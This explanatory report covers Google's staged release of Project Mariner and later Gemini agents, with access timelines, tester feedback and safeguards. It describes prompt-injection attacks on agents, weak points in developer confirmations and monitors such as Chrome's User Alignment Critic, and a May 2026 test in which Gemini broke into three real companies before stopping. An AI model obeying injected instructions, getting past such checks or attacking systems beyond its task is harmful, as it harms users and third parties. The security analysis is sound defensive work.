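# Google's Staged Release of Project Mariner and Other Gemini Agents

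## What Project Mariner was and why Google began with trusted testers

Project Mariner was an experimental AI agent from Google that operated a web browser for its user. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as clicking through websites or changing code, rather than only answering questions. Google announced Mariner on 11 December 2024 alongside Gemini 2.0, the family of AI models behind it. It shut Mariner down in May 2026, when most of its features moved into other Google products, according to Android Authority. The December announcement also covered Jules, an agent that works on software developers' code, and an updated Project Astra, an assistant that talks about what a phone's camera shows. The general public could not use any of these three products that day. Google gave them to "trusted testers", its name for people or companies it selects to use a product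 before a wider release and report back.

Google later released most of its agents in similar steps, first to testers, then to paying subscribers or developers, and sometimes to everyone. Outsiders have had trouble telling how much of this was due to caution, how much to products that did not work well enough yet, and how much to commercial motives. The December launch offers some evidence for each.

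In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that all Gemini users could try an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash straight away, and that subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan would get Deep Research, a feature that explores a topic and compiles a report. But Google restricted access to the model's ability to act in a browser, where the user might already be signed in to an email account and several shops.

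### How Mariner worked

Jaclyn Konzelmann, the Google product director who led the project, said in Sequoia Capital's May 2025 podcast *Google I/O Afterparty* that it began in mid-2024. In October 2024, before the launch, Erin Woo reported in *Google Preps AI That Takes Over Computers* that Google was building the browser agent under the code name Project Jarvis and planned to preview it as early as December, together with its next flagship model.

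Mariner relied on computer use, a model's ability to operate software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. An experimental extension (a small add-on program) gave Google's Chrome browser a side panel, which the user opened to type a request. The extension sent a screenshot of the open tab to Gemini, which ran on Google's servers. Gemini worked out a plan and sent back an instruction, such as to click a button or type into a box. The extension carried out the instruction and sent Gemini a screenshot of the changed page. This cycle repeated until the task was done or the user stopped it.

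Google never published a formal description of this loop, but academic papers describe similar agents formally. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives its agent's next action as a_t = M(c_t), where M is the model, *t* counts the steps, and c_t is the context. The context consists of the user's instruction, every page the agent has observed so far, and every action it has taken. In practice, He and colleagues kept only the three latest observations, because a long history of old pages could confuse the model.

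This design causes two of Mariner's problems. The agent is slow because every click requires a new call to a large model, and whatever appears on the page becomes part of the model's input, including text written by strangers. Konzelmann's team still chose screenshots over reading a page's underlying code because they wanted a skill that would carry over to software other than websites.

### How well it worked

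Google's headline figure was 83.5% on WebVoyager, the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that He and colleagues had published with their agent. It contains 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. One task is to find the nearest place to a given zip code to pick up a particular iPad cover. A person or another AI model uses the screenshots and the agent's answer to judge whether it completed the task, and wasted steps do not count against it. The original version of He and colleagues' agent had scored 59.1%, so 83.5% within the year looked like a large advance.

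WebVoyager was a weak guide to everyday use, though. It omits every site that requires a login, which excludes email, banking and most of what people would want an agent to do, and many of its tasks are easy. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a deliberately naive agent that typed a query into Google Search and clicked on a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They then ran six better-known agents on a more varied set of 300 tasks across 136 websites. The best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61%, although OpenAI had reported a WebVoyager score close to 90%. Mariner was not in that comparison, but there is no obvious reason why its score would have held up better. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) also finds that the benchmark's success criteria are ambiguous, so it is unclear whether an agent's score would stay the same from one run to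 the next.

At launch, Google reported a score of 83.5% for what it called a "single agent setup". AI Agent Index's *Mariner*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, gives 90.5% on the same benchmark, but that figure may be for a different configuration.

The demonstrations were less impressive than either number. In The Verge's *Google’s AI enters its ‘agentic era’* (2024), the reporter watched a Google employee ask Mariner to add the vegetables from a recipe to a Safeway shopping cart, and thought that doing it by hand would probably have been quicker. In Google's own video, Konzelmann asked for the contact details of four outdoor companies. The agent finished without help, but Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* put the time at close to 12 minutes, or about three minutes per company. Engadget also noted that Konzelmann had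 worded the request carefully, telling the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it.

Konzelmann brought up the agent's slowness unprompted with The Verge, calling it "partly technical limitations, partly by design". The deliberate slowness lets users follow each step and pause or stop the agent. His answer is frank but hard to use as evidence, because he did not say how much of the delay was deliberate, and outside observers cannot distinguish a delay caused by a slow model from one meant to let users intervene.

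### Google's stated reasons

*Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) gives the fullest statement of Google's reasons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote this part of the launch post with the laboratory's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. They wrote that agents raised many questions of safety and security, so Google was taking "an exploratory and gradual approach to development". This meant building several prototypes, adding safety training in rounds, assessing risks, and working with trusted testers and outside experts. Google's Responsibility and Safety Committee, an internal review group, had helped to identify the risks, but they did not report what the committee had found or whether it had asked for any changes.

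The risk Google described most concretely was prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or document are meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes. A hidden line might tell the agent to forget its task and forward the user's emails to an attacker. An agent with access to the mailbox might actually send them, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Google was training Mariner's model to rank the user's instructions above anything it read from third parties, but its post is inconsistent about how far this had got. In one sentence Google is still "working to ensure the model learns" the skill, and in the next the training already "prevents users from being exposed" to fraud. The first version is more believable, and unfinished training is a good reason to keep the testing group small. Google also restricted what the agent could do, such as by requiring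 the user's confirmation before a purchase.

Another reason was that Mariner was unreliable, which Google openly acknowledged. It called Mariner a "research prototype", its label for an experimental system not yet offered as a finished product. "Is it always accurate? Not yet," Konzelmann told The New York Times, in a report that also ran in the Oman Observer as *Google unveils AI agent that can use websites on its own*. Safety and quality are hard to separate here, because a mistake that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can cost money in an agent. Harry McCracken, who saw a demonstration for Fast Company Middle East's *Google’s new AI projects aren’t ready for the masses yet. Good!*, imagined Mariner mistakenly buying 10,000 onions.

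Other remarks from the same week were about ordinary reasons for testing any product early and had little to do with danger. Kavukcuoglu told McCracken that academic benchmarks no longer settled which system was best, because a model's ability had to fit the way people used the application around it. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu hoped that what Google learned from testers would help it put these abilities into more products. Konzelmann wanted the testers' help to make Mariner "faster and smoother", according to Tom's Guide's *Google reveals Project Mariner*.

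Google did not offer commercial reasons, but the timing suggests some. Woo reported in October that the preview was tied to the new flagship model. That same week, Anthropic, a rival AI company, announced a similar product. Releasing the browser agent to testers let Google show it at the model's launch without supporting it for millions of people. The Verge's reporter guessed that embarrassment over the "pizza glue stuff" had also put Google off large-scale tests. Earlier that year, Google's AI-written search summaries had advised putting glue on pizza. McCracken also thought Google had released some AI features with too little testing, and approved of the slower start for that reason.

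The strength of Google's safety reasons depends partly on evidence it did not publish. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu referred to "extensive risk assessments", but the AI Agent Index entry lists no published safety evaluation of Mariner and no public results from outside red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Google may well have done this work, but nobody outside the company could check it.

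### Who the testers were

Google did not publish the number of Mariner's testers or its criteria for choosing them. Other details come from remarks to journalists. Tom's Guide reported that people in the United States could sign up on the project's website, and Google picked testers by hand. The New York Times described "a small number of testers outside the company". Five months later, on the Sequoia Capital podcast, Konzelmann spoke of "a large group of trusted testers". Both descriptions may be accurate, since the group could have grown.

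Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, told McCracken that most of the testers were already familiar with AI, because the project was at such an early stage, and that Google wanted to add academics, civil society groups and the broader public as testing expanded. The initial group was sensible for finding bugs but poor for learning how ordinary people would get into trouble, since experienced users are presumably quicker to notice when an agent has gone wrong. Google also did not publish guidance like Anthropic's for its later browser pilot, which asked for testers whose computer setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

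The testers' feedback is better documented. Konzelmann recalled on the podcast that they enjoyed watching the cursor move by itself but soon asked to have their browser back, because Mariner took it over while it worked. They also found the full record of a finished task too long to watch and wanted a short summary they could use to check the result. Google responded by moving Mariner to virtual machines (simulated computers on Google's servers), where it could run up to ten tasks in the background. Users could still watch, pause or take over.

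This bears on Konzelmann's earlier remark, "partly by design". In December 2024, having the user watch every step was a safety feature. By May 2025, Google had made it optional because testers found it tiresome. The feedback Konzelmann recounted was all about convenience. Testers may also have reported security problems, but if so, Google left them out of its public account.

### Earlier uses of trusted testers

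Google had used what it called trusted testers before it had agents to release. On 6 February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Google was opening its chatbot Bard to trusted testers and would release it to the public "in the coming weeks". Google would combine the testers' feedback with its own internal tests to check Bard's answers for quality, safety and grounding in real-world information. It also chose a smaller version of its language model, which needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people.

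Bard's trusted-tester stage lasted about six weeks. It ended on 21 March, when Google opened a waitlist as it tried to counter Microsoft's early lead in AI search (Fortune, 2023). Google had hand-picked the testers, who were described as a "small group", but Fortune reported a day later that they included about 80,000 Google employees. Pichai warned staff in a memo that "things will go wrong" once the public had access.

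Google moved more slowly with Project Astra. It first showed Astra in May 2024 and had testers using it on Android phones before the December update, which made it better at understanding accents and extended its memory within a session from 45 seconds of video to ten minutes. Google then added more testers, planned a small trial on prototype glasses and, according to Axios' *Hands on with Project Astra, Google's see-all assistant* (2024), started a waitlist. Astra raised different safety questions from Mariner because it mostly watched and talked. King's team was considering how much personality the assistant should have and how its ability to remember what it saw affected privacy.

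On its *Project Astra* page, Google DeepMind invites blind and low-vision people to join a trusted tester program for one later version of Astra, a prototype that describes their surroundings. A human professional supervises the prototype while they use it.

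## How access widened, product by product

Google ended the tester-only stage for both Mariner and Jules on 20 May 2025, the first day of I/O, its annual developer conference. It opened Jules to everyone but limited Mariner to people in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer AI subscription, at $249.99 a month. At the same event, Pichai (2025) announced in *Google I/O 2025* that outside developers would get Mariner's computer-use abilities through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software call Google's models.

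The table lists these releases and the ones that followed. Google often spread a release over several days, so each date is the day the release began.

| Agent | Stage | Date | Days since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | Trusted testers | 11 December 2024 | |
| | US AI Ultra subscribers | 20 May 2025 | 160 |
| | Shutdown | 4 May 2026 | 349 |
| Jules | Trusted testers | 11 December 2024 | |
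| | Public beta, worldwide | 20 May 2025 | 160 |
| | Out of beta, with paid plans | 6 August 2025 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Trusted testers | By 20 May 2025 | |
| | Public preview for developers | 7 October 2025 | At least 140 |
| Gemini Agent | Launch in the Gemini app | November 2025 | |
| Auto browse | Launch in Chrome | 28 January 2026 | Start of testing unknown |
| Gemini Spark | Trusted testers | Week of 19 May 2026 | |
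| | US AI Ultra subscribers | 29 May 2026 | About 10 |
| | First countries outside the US | 17 June 2026 | 19 |
| | US AI Pro subscribers | 16 July 2026 | 29 |
| | Free in six countries, as "Tasks" | 17 November 2026 | 124 |
| | Free in 184 more markets | 2 December 2026 | 15 |
| Workplace Gemini agent | Private preview | 8 October 2026 | |

### Mariner and Jules

Mariner and Jules each spent 160 days with testers. Google almost certainly timed both releases to its I/O conference, since Mariner clicked through live websites and Jules edited code, and there is no reason why both should have become ready on the same day. Google's tone had also changed since December, when Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described a gradual approach. At I/O, Pichai told the audience that Google was "shipping faster than ever" and showed a timeline headed "Shipping at a relentless pace". He was talking mostly about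 models, though, and he still called Mariner an early research prototype.

For judging whether concern about harm shaped Google's releases, who got access is better evidence than when they got it. Jules works on a copy of a developer's project in a virtual machine. According to *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025), it presents a plan before it changes any code and a list of its changes at the end. A developer who dislikes the result can throw it away. Mariner acted on live websites, where nobody can take back a sent message and a mistaken order may be hard to cancel. Google opened Jules to far more people than Mariner, as a company worried about harm would. Jules had no waitlist and was available wherever Google offered the underlying Gemini model.

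Commercial motives would also have led Google to limit Mariner to Ultra subscribers. Google introduced the Ultra plan that month, and access to Mariner gave people a reason to buy it. Mariner was also expensive to run, and a high price kept the number of users down. The price was a crude safety measure. Google had picked its first testers by hand, but now anyone in the United States who paid $249.99 could use Mariner, however little they knew about AI.

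Google had also promised to bring Mariner to subscribers in more countries, but it apparently never announced that expansion in the 349 days before it shut the project down.

Jules left beta much faster, after 78 days. Google introduced paid plans with higher task limits the same day, in *Jules is out of beta!* (2025). Korevec had said in May that pricing would follow the beta. The free version still allowed 15 tasks a day and three at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes Jules, its AI coding agent, available to everyone* (2025). The end of the beta changed pricing more than access, since everyone had been able to sign up since May.

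### Computer use for developers

The developers who tested computer use were a different kind of trusted tester. Pichai named two companies, UiPath and Automation Anywhere, which sell software for automating office work. They knew the problems of automation well and might later pay Google for the model. He said they were "already starting to build with it" but gave no start date, so the testing stage lasted at least 140 days.

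Pichai had promised wider access "this summer". Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced the public preview on 7 October 2025, about two weeks into autumn. Google did not explain the delay, but it may have been waiting for a better model. By October it had a competitive one, which it reported was more than 70% accurate on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' benchmark, where OpenAI's Operator had scored 61%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different setups.

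Before the preview, Google's teams were already using the model in production to test user interfaces, and versions of it powered Mariner and some features of AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. So some of Google's customers were using versions of the model before most outside developers could build with it. That order makes some sense as a precaution. Google can decide which actions need the user's approval in its own products, but it depends on developers to set up many of the safeguards once it releases the model through an API. Google DeepMind urged those developers to test their systems thoroughly before launch. The order may also reflect ordinary business practice, since most companies try new technology in their own products before they sell it to others.

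### What Google reported from testing

Nearly everything Google published about these tests was product feedback. At I/O, Pichai described two abilities Mariner had gained since December. One was multitasking, which Konzelmann's team had added after testers asked for their browser back. The other was "teach and repeat", in which a user shows Mariner a task once and it learns a plan for similar tasks. Pichai did not attribute "teach and repeat" to testers, and the team may already have planned it.

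Jules's beta produced the only large usage figures. Testers gave it hundreds of thousands of tasks, SiliconANGLE reported, and it made more than 140,000 public commits, which are saved changes to code that anyone can inspect. That is good evidence of heavy use by real developers but weaker evidence of quality, because Google did not publish how many of the changes developers kept or how many tasks failed. Some clearly did fail, since the improvements Google listed in August included bug fixes "so Jules gets stuck less". Another improvement made Jules better at following the instructions that developers leave for agents in a project file. Google also had Jules plan with Gemini 2.5's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and reported that this led to better plans and more finished tasks.

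Neither Korevec's post nor the August notice mentions a security problem that a tester found or a safeguard that Google added in response. When Google DeepMind released the computer-use model, it published a system card, a document on the model's risks and safety work, which covers misuse by users, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injection. But the section of its announcement about early testers reported only what they had built (personal assistants, workflow automation and interface tests) and that they had "seen strong results".

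Google may have had good reason to withhold details of successful prompt injections, since publishing them would help attackers, at least until the weaknesses were fixed. But it could have published how many attacks testers tried and what share succeeded without revealing any methods. Without these figures, outsiders can see that staged testing improved the products but cannot tell whether it made them safer.

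### From Mariner to Gemini Agent and Chrome

Google added Mariner's technology to other products while access to Mariner itself stayed the same. At I/O in 2025, Pichai promised that an experimental Agent Mode would come "soon" to subscribers in the Gemini app. In his example, the agent would help someone find an apartment by searching listings on the property site Zillow, adjusting the filters and booking a tour. He said companies like Zillow would benefit by gaining customers. Google launched Gemini Agent in the app that November, about six months later.

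The next product was auto browse, which lets Gemini open websites and click through them inside Chrome. It launched on 28 January 2026, 413 days after the first outsiders had tried Mariner in the same browser. Google had used testers again. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), Charmaine D'Silva, a product director, said they had used it to schedule appointments and fill out tedious forms, among other tasks. In December 2024, Google had hoped that lessons from testers would help it bring agents into more products. This suggests that they did, although it took more than a year.

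Mariner had little use left by the time Google shut it down on 4 May 2026. Wired had reported in March that Google had moved staff off the project. A user on the social network X spotted the shutdown notice on Mariner's web page, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Nothing in that article suggests a safety problem. Android Authority blamed the computing power that such agents need, their slowness and their occasional wrong choices, which are close to the weaknesses reporters had noticed at the first demonstrations. It also noted that interest had moved to agents that edit files and write code. Google never extended access to Mariner beyond US Ultra subscribers, and the simplest explanation is that the product remained unfinished until Google had a better place to use the technology.

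### Gemini Spark

Two weeks after the shutdown, at I/O on 19 May 2026, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs on Google's servers and keeps working after the user closes their laptop or locks their phone. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that Spark also connects to the user's Gmail, documents and other personal information. This makes prompt injection a more direct worry than it was for Mariner, because anyone who knows the user's email address can send a message that Spark may read.

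Spark spent about ten days with trusted testers, although its greater risk would have justified a longer test than Mariner's. Android Central's *Planning a wedding?* reported that testers would get Spark that week and US Ultra subscribers the next, and Jetstream's *Gemini Spark Rolls Out to All Google AI Ultra Members* (2026) dated the subscribers' release to Friday 29 May. Google had therefore announced when subscribers would get Spark before testers could have told it much. A serious discovery might still have delayed the release, but Google evidently did not expect that.

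The ten-day test left very little time to find a problem, fix it and have testers check the fix. Its length can still be reasonably defended, because Google had by then run Mariner for almost 17 months, Gemini Agent for six and auto browse for nearly four, and much of what it had learned would carry over. Its staff may also have used Spark for a long time before the announcement.

Google then widened access to Gemini Spark more slowly, among paying customers. US subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, had a beta, so they took over some of the role that hand-picked testers had played in 2024. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) dates the first release outside the United States to 17 June, and the release to Ultra subscribers in nearly all of Gemini's remaining markets to 14 July. Two days later, Google began to include US subscribers to AI Pro, a cheaper plan. *More people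 can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) dates that last step to 24 July. Both dates may be right, since Google was adding people gradually.

Spark was also changing quickly during these weeks. On 29 June Google enabled it to read comments in Google Docs and let users connect it to other services of their choice. By mid-July it could order through the grocery service Instacart, edit shared documents and help with a growing list of other apps. Each addition made the agent more useful, but several also gave strangers another way to get it to read their text. Google expanded the product and its group of users at the same time, whereas a strict staged release would hold the product steady while the group grew, so that the company could tell which change had caused a problem. Google's release notes for June and July cover countries, languages, apps and notifications,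 and describe no security problems.

In October Google replaced the Spark name in the app with a button labelled "Task", as Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*. Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026) confirms that the agent Google made free on 17 November is Spark under a new name. Adults in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea could now use it without a subscription, 172 days after the first Ultra subscribers got access. Google again added abilities on the same day, including phone calls to businesses and purchases through Google Pay. This time, however, the new features started only in the United States, according to *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) by Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app. Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'*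 (2026) lists signing in to users' accounts with saved passwords among the US-only features. Google may have kept payments and passwords to one country because they are riskier, but payment systems and telephone rules also differ between countries.

Only 15 days later, Google extended free access to 184 more markets. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reports that Woodward attributed the expansion to new Gemini models. Those models may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have been cheap enough to give away, and the two explanations have very different implications for how careful Google was being.

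Safety testing does not easily explain the choice of countries. Five of the six countries that got free access in November (all but the United States) had been on Google's list of exclusions in June. Language may have been the obstacle in Japan and South Korea, since Google added all of the Gemini app's languages in July, but it can hardly have been the obstacle in Australia. *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích* (Kárník, 2026) reported that the European Economic Area was still waiting in December. Google had given no reason for leaving it out when *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) covered the exclusion in September. Simons suspected privacy rules, and Woodward hoped to add Europe next. If the law is the reason, European users waited longer mainly because of their regulators, not Google's own caution.

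### The workplace agent

Google was more restrictive with its workplace Gemini agent, which Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian introduced on 8 October in *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026). Google offered it only to business customers in a private preview and did not announce a date for a wider release. The agent works across Google's office software, Slack and Microsoft 365, and can hand parts of a job to specialised sub-agents, according to *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026). *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it can also run the code it writes.

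Google still restricted early access to a new agent almost two years after Mariner. An error in a company's systems can affect every employee and customer, which is a good reason to begin with a few businesses that have their own security staff. Starting with a few businesses is also the usual way to sell new software to large customers, who expect help setting it up and a say in what the supplier builds next.

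## What the agents were kept from doing

Google also limited what its agents could do, whoever was using them. These limits mattered more as access widened, because Google could no longer count on users being familiar with AI. They are also useful evidence about Google's motives, because a company can have many reasons to keep a product from most people but fewer to block something its agent is able to do.

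Google set different limits for Mariner in December 2024, the Computer Use model in October 2025 and Chrome in December 2025. A grocery order is useful for comparing them because it includes both harmless steps, such as searching for carrots, and risky ones, such as signing in and paying.

### Mariner's first limits

In December 2024, a user could ask Mariner to buy the ingredients for a recipe. Mariner would open the supermarket's website, search for each item and fill the cart, as it did in a demonstration watched by The Verge's reporter. It could not accept cookies, agree to terms of service or enter card details, so the user had to do those things. It asked for approval before other sensitive steps. It worked only in the active tab, and the user had to leave the browser alone while it shopped.

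The ban on card details is good evidence of caution. An agent that can type "carrots" into a search box can also type a card number into a payment form, so a lack of skill does not explain the ban. Google may also have had a commercial reason, which was to avoid arguments over who pays for a mistaken order. The ban on accepting terms of service makes sense for similar reasons, since a user who never saw an agreement might later dispute it.

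The reason for the active-tab rule is less clear. Kavukcuoglu said the rule was intentional and let users see what the agent was doing. That is plausible, but the rule was probably also the easiest to build, because Mariner's extension worked by sending Gemini screenshots of the open tab.

### Moving Mariner to the cloud

Google dropped the active-tab rule within six months. Once Mariner ran on virtual machines, it could shop for groceries, compare flights and search for apartments all at once while the user did something else. This was a large improvement because Mariner was slow, and users no longer had to wait for it.

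Nobody can follow ten tasks at once, so many users would first learn of a mistake from the summary at the end. That is soon enough to reject a bad flight recommendation, but not to stop a message from going to the wrong person.

Google probably lost less oversight than this suggests, because few people would watch a slow cursor closely for long. With confirmations, users need to pay attention only when it matters, but the system must first identify a step as sensitive. An attentive user might notice that the agent was ordering from a supermarket in the wrong city, a mistake that no list of sensitive actions is likely to cover.

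The move also had a security benefit. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection in the user's own browser can reach every account signed in there. A new browser on Google's servers has none of those logins until the user signs in. Running Mariner in the cloud made it harder to supervise, but may have left attackers less to steal. Google reversed this tradeoff in January 2026, when auto browse put an agent back in the user's own Chrome.

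### What Google left to developers

Google controlled all of Mariner, but other companies would build the products that used the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. The model works in the same loop as Mariner, except that the developer's program replaces Google's extension. With each screenshot, the program sends the model the page's address and a history of recent actions. Either a safety check or the user can end the loop.

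The model only proposes clicks, and the developer's program makes them. This gives Google a chance to check each action before it happens. A safety service separate from the model assesses the proposal, and Google's *Computer use*, the current guide for developers, describes three outcomes:

- **Allow:** the program can go ahead, for instance by adding carrots to the cart.
- **Ask:** the program must get the user's approval first, for instance before it places the order.
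- **Block:** the program should not carry out the action at all.

With this model, the agent could complete a grocery purchase itself once the user approved. Mariner had not gone that far in December 2024.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists the actions that need confirmation, including payments, access to health or financial records, sending messages, and changing or managing files. The safety service also blocks websites known for illegal or dangerous content. Google DeepMind also trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and to follow a developer's instructions to ask about them, so there is some protection if either the model or the service misses one.

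The current guide, which also covers Gemini 4, adds several categories, including creating accounts and accepting legal terms. The user still has to take over for cookie banners, as with Mariner in 2024. Google has kept its default limits on cookies and contracts for almost two years while relaxing the one on payments, although a mistaken payment would usually do more harm. Google may have been guided more by legal worries than by the size of the danger.

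Developers can switch off some of these categories. In Google's example, a developer turns off the rule about changing data for an agent that deletes old log files. This is sensible, since an agent that asked about every file would be useless for the job. Google could hardly write one set of rules to suit everyone, because only the developer knows what the agent is for.

Google's decision to leave other duties to developers is harder to justify. Its terms forbid developers to bypass a required confirmation, but their own software handles the confirmation. When a user approves an action, the program sends Google a value acknowledging the safety decision. That value doesn't prove that a person saw the question. In the guide's sample code, the function that should ask the user is a placeholder that prints the warning and continues. A competent developer would replace it, but anyone who copied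 it unchanged would have an agent that approved its own purchases. The model card also accepts confirmation from "a developer or user", so the person who approves a payment may not be the one whose money is spent.

The guide also describes a check for prompt injection, which scans each screenshot for hidden instructions and stops the agent if it finds any. The check is off by default, and the guide does not explain why. It may slow the agent down or raise too many false alarms. Google presumably wants developers to use it, since the guide's main worked example turns it on. But many developers will never change a default setting, and prompt injection was the danger Google had described most concretely when it launched Mariner.

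Google also advises developers to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, so that its mistakes cannot affect the rest of their systems.

### Safeguards in Chrome

With auto browse, Google again controlled the whole product, and it built in much more protection. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design seven weeks before launch. The design assumes that web pages will sometimes fool the main model, which Parker calls "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it has to read them.

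In Chrome, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action that the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered content from the web page, so hidden text cannot influence it directly. Suppose the agent is ordering groceries and a recipe page contains a hidden instruction to open the user's email. The critic receives a proposal to visit an email site, which is unrelated to the grocery order, and should reject it. The main model must then make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return the task to the user.

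The drawback is that the checker has less context for determining whether an action serves the user's goal. A bad purchase can look like a good one in a short description. For example, the 10,000 onions that McCracken imagined could be described simply as groceries.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. In the full design, it keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For the grocery order, the recipe site could go on the first list and the supermarket on the second. The agent could then copy the ingredients into the supermarket's search box but could not open the user's bank site. A separate check determines whether a new site is relevant, again without access to the page's text. This limits the damage even when a prompt injection works, because the agent can take information from and send it to only a few sites.

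Google launched with only part of the full design, the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker said that getting the balance right was hard "without seeing how users' tasks interact with these guardrails", and that Google would adjust them to reduce friction and improve security.

One of Google's better arguments for learning from release is that engineers can guess which sites a grocery order needs, but will not think of every shop that sends customers to another company's site to pay. If the limits are too tight, ordinary tasks fail and users complain. Real use reveals much less about limits that are too loose, because a user whose data has leaked may never find out. If Google listened only to users, it would tend to loosen the rules, as it did when Mariner's testers asked for their browser back.

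To find limits that were too loose, Google also built automated systems that create malicious test sites and try to mislead the agent. It judged each change to the software by the share of these attacks that succeeded, but Parker did not give that figure. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing a serious breach of Chrome's security boundaries.

The last safeguard is user confirmation. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, which it identifies from a fixed list that web pages cannot override. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. Confirmation is less dependable for purchases and messages, where the agent "will try to pause", because software must first recognise that the step is important.

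When the agent pauses, it either asks for permission or has the user complete the step. In Google's example, it adds T-shirts to a cart, stops at the payment page and offers the user a button to take over. A grocery order would end in much the same way, close to where Mariner had stopped a year earlier. Google already had a model that could complete a purchase after approval, so it seems to have deliberately chosen to be more careful in a browser with the user's logins. Google went further in November 2026, when it added purchases through Google Pay to the Gemini app's agent.

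### How well Gemini resists prompt injection

Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* in May 2025, the month it opened Mariner to subscribers. Its researchers attacked versions of Gemini that could use tools and reach a user's data, counting an attack as successful if the model did what the attacker wanted. On average, the success rate was about 47% lower for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0, the family behind the original Mariner.

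Some results were much worse than the average. In one case, attacks on Gemini 2.5 still succeeded 94.6% of the time, until an additional defence reduced that to 6.2%. This is a strong argument for adding safeguards around a model, as Google later did in Chrome, rather than relying on the model's training alone. The figures do not measure the risk to ordinary users, who will seldom face a determined attacker. They also come from tests of tool use, so an agent that reads screenshots could do better or worse.

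The researchers also found that more capable models are not always safer. Woodward attributed the free expansion of December 2026 to new models, but a better model may choose the right groceries more often without being any better at ignoring a hidden instruction.

Some evidence on Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests whether attackers can get agents to leak data or tamper with systems during realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's strongest models. PromptArmor has an interest in making its test look hard. If its claim is right, though, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark, which would be a big improvement on Gemini 2.5, even though some attacks still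 succeed.

Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". If so, Google could not have been waiting for a complete solution before it released its agents. It had to decide how much risk was acceptable for each group of users, and it has not published a threshold.

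Outside researchers have also found weaknesses that Google missed. The security company Tenable reported three in Gemini's assistant features, including one in its browsing tool. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, they put users' private data, such as saved information and location, at risk of theft. Google has since fixed all three. The flaws were outside Mariner but involved the same basic problem, which is that an AI system with access to private data also reads text from strangers.

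### The break-ins of May 2026

Confirmations and site limits protect people who use a finished product. They did not help in May 2026, when Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, was running the test (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It had asked Gemini to break into a fictional company's software and retrieve some information, a common exercise known as "capture the flag".

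Two mistakes turned the exercise into real break-ins. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had accidentally left internet access on. Gemini went online and used basic hacking techniques on systems it took to be part of the test. It stopped after working out that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reported that Gemini did not retrieve any information from them.

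According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the break-ins caused no damage and were not a case of misalignment, meaning that the model had not been pursuing aims of its own. That seems fair, since Irregular had told Gemini to break into a company and Gemini picked the wrong one. To its credit, Gemini stopped, but only once it was already inside, so its judgement limited the harm without preventing the break-ins. A model slower to notice its mistake could have done much more damage.

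Staged release could not have prevented the break-ins, because it controls which customers get a product, and they happened in testing. Testing can be more dangerous than release, since evaluators deliberately ask a model to do things that Google would try to stop a customer from doing. The tests needed the isolation that Google recommends to developers. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards for such tests, so Irregular may not have been solely at fault.

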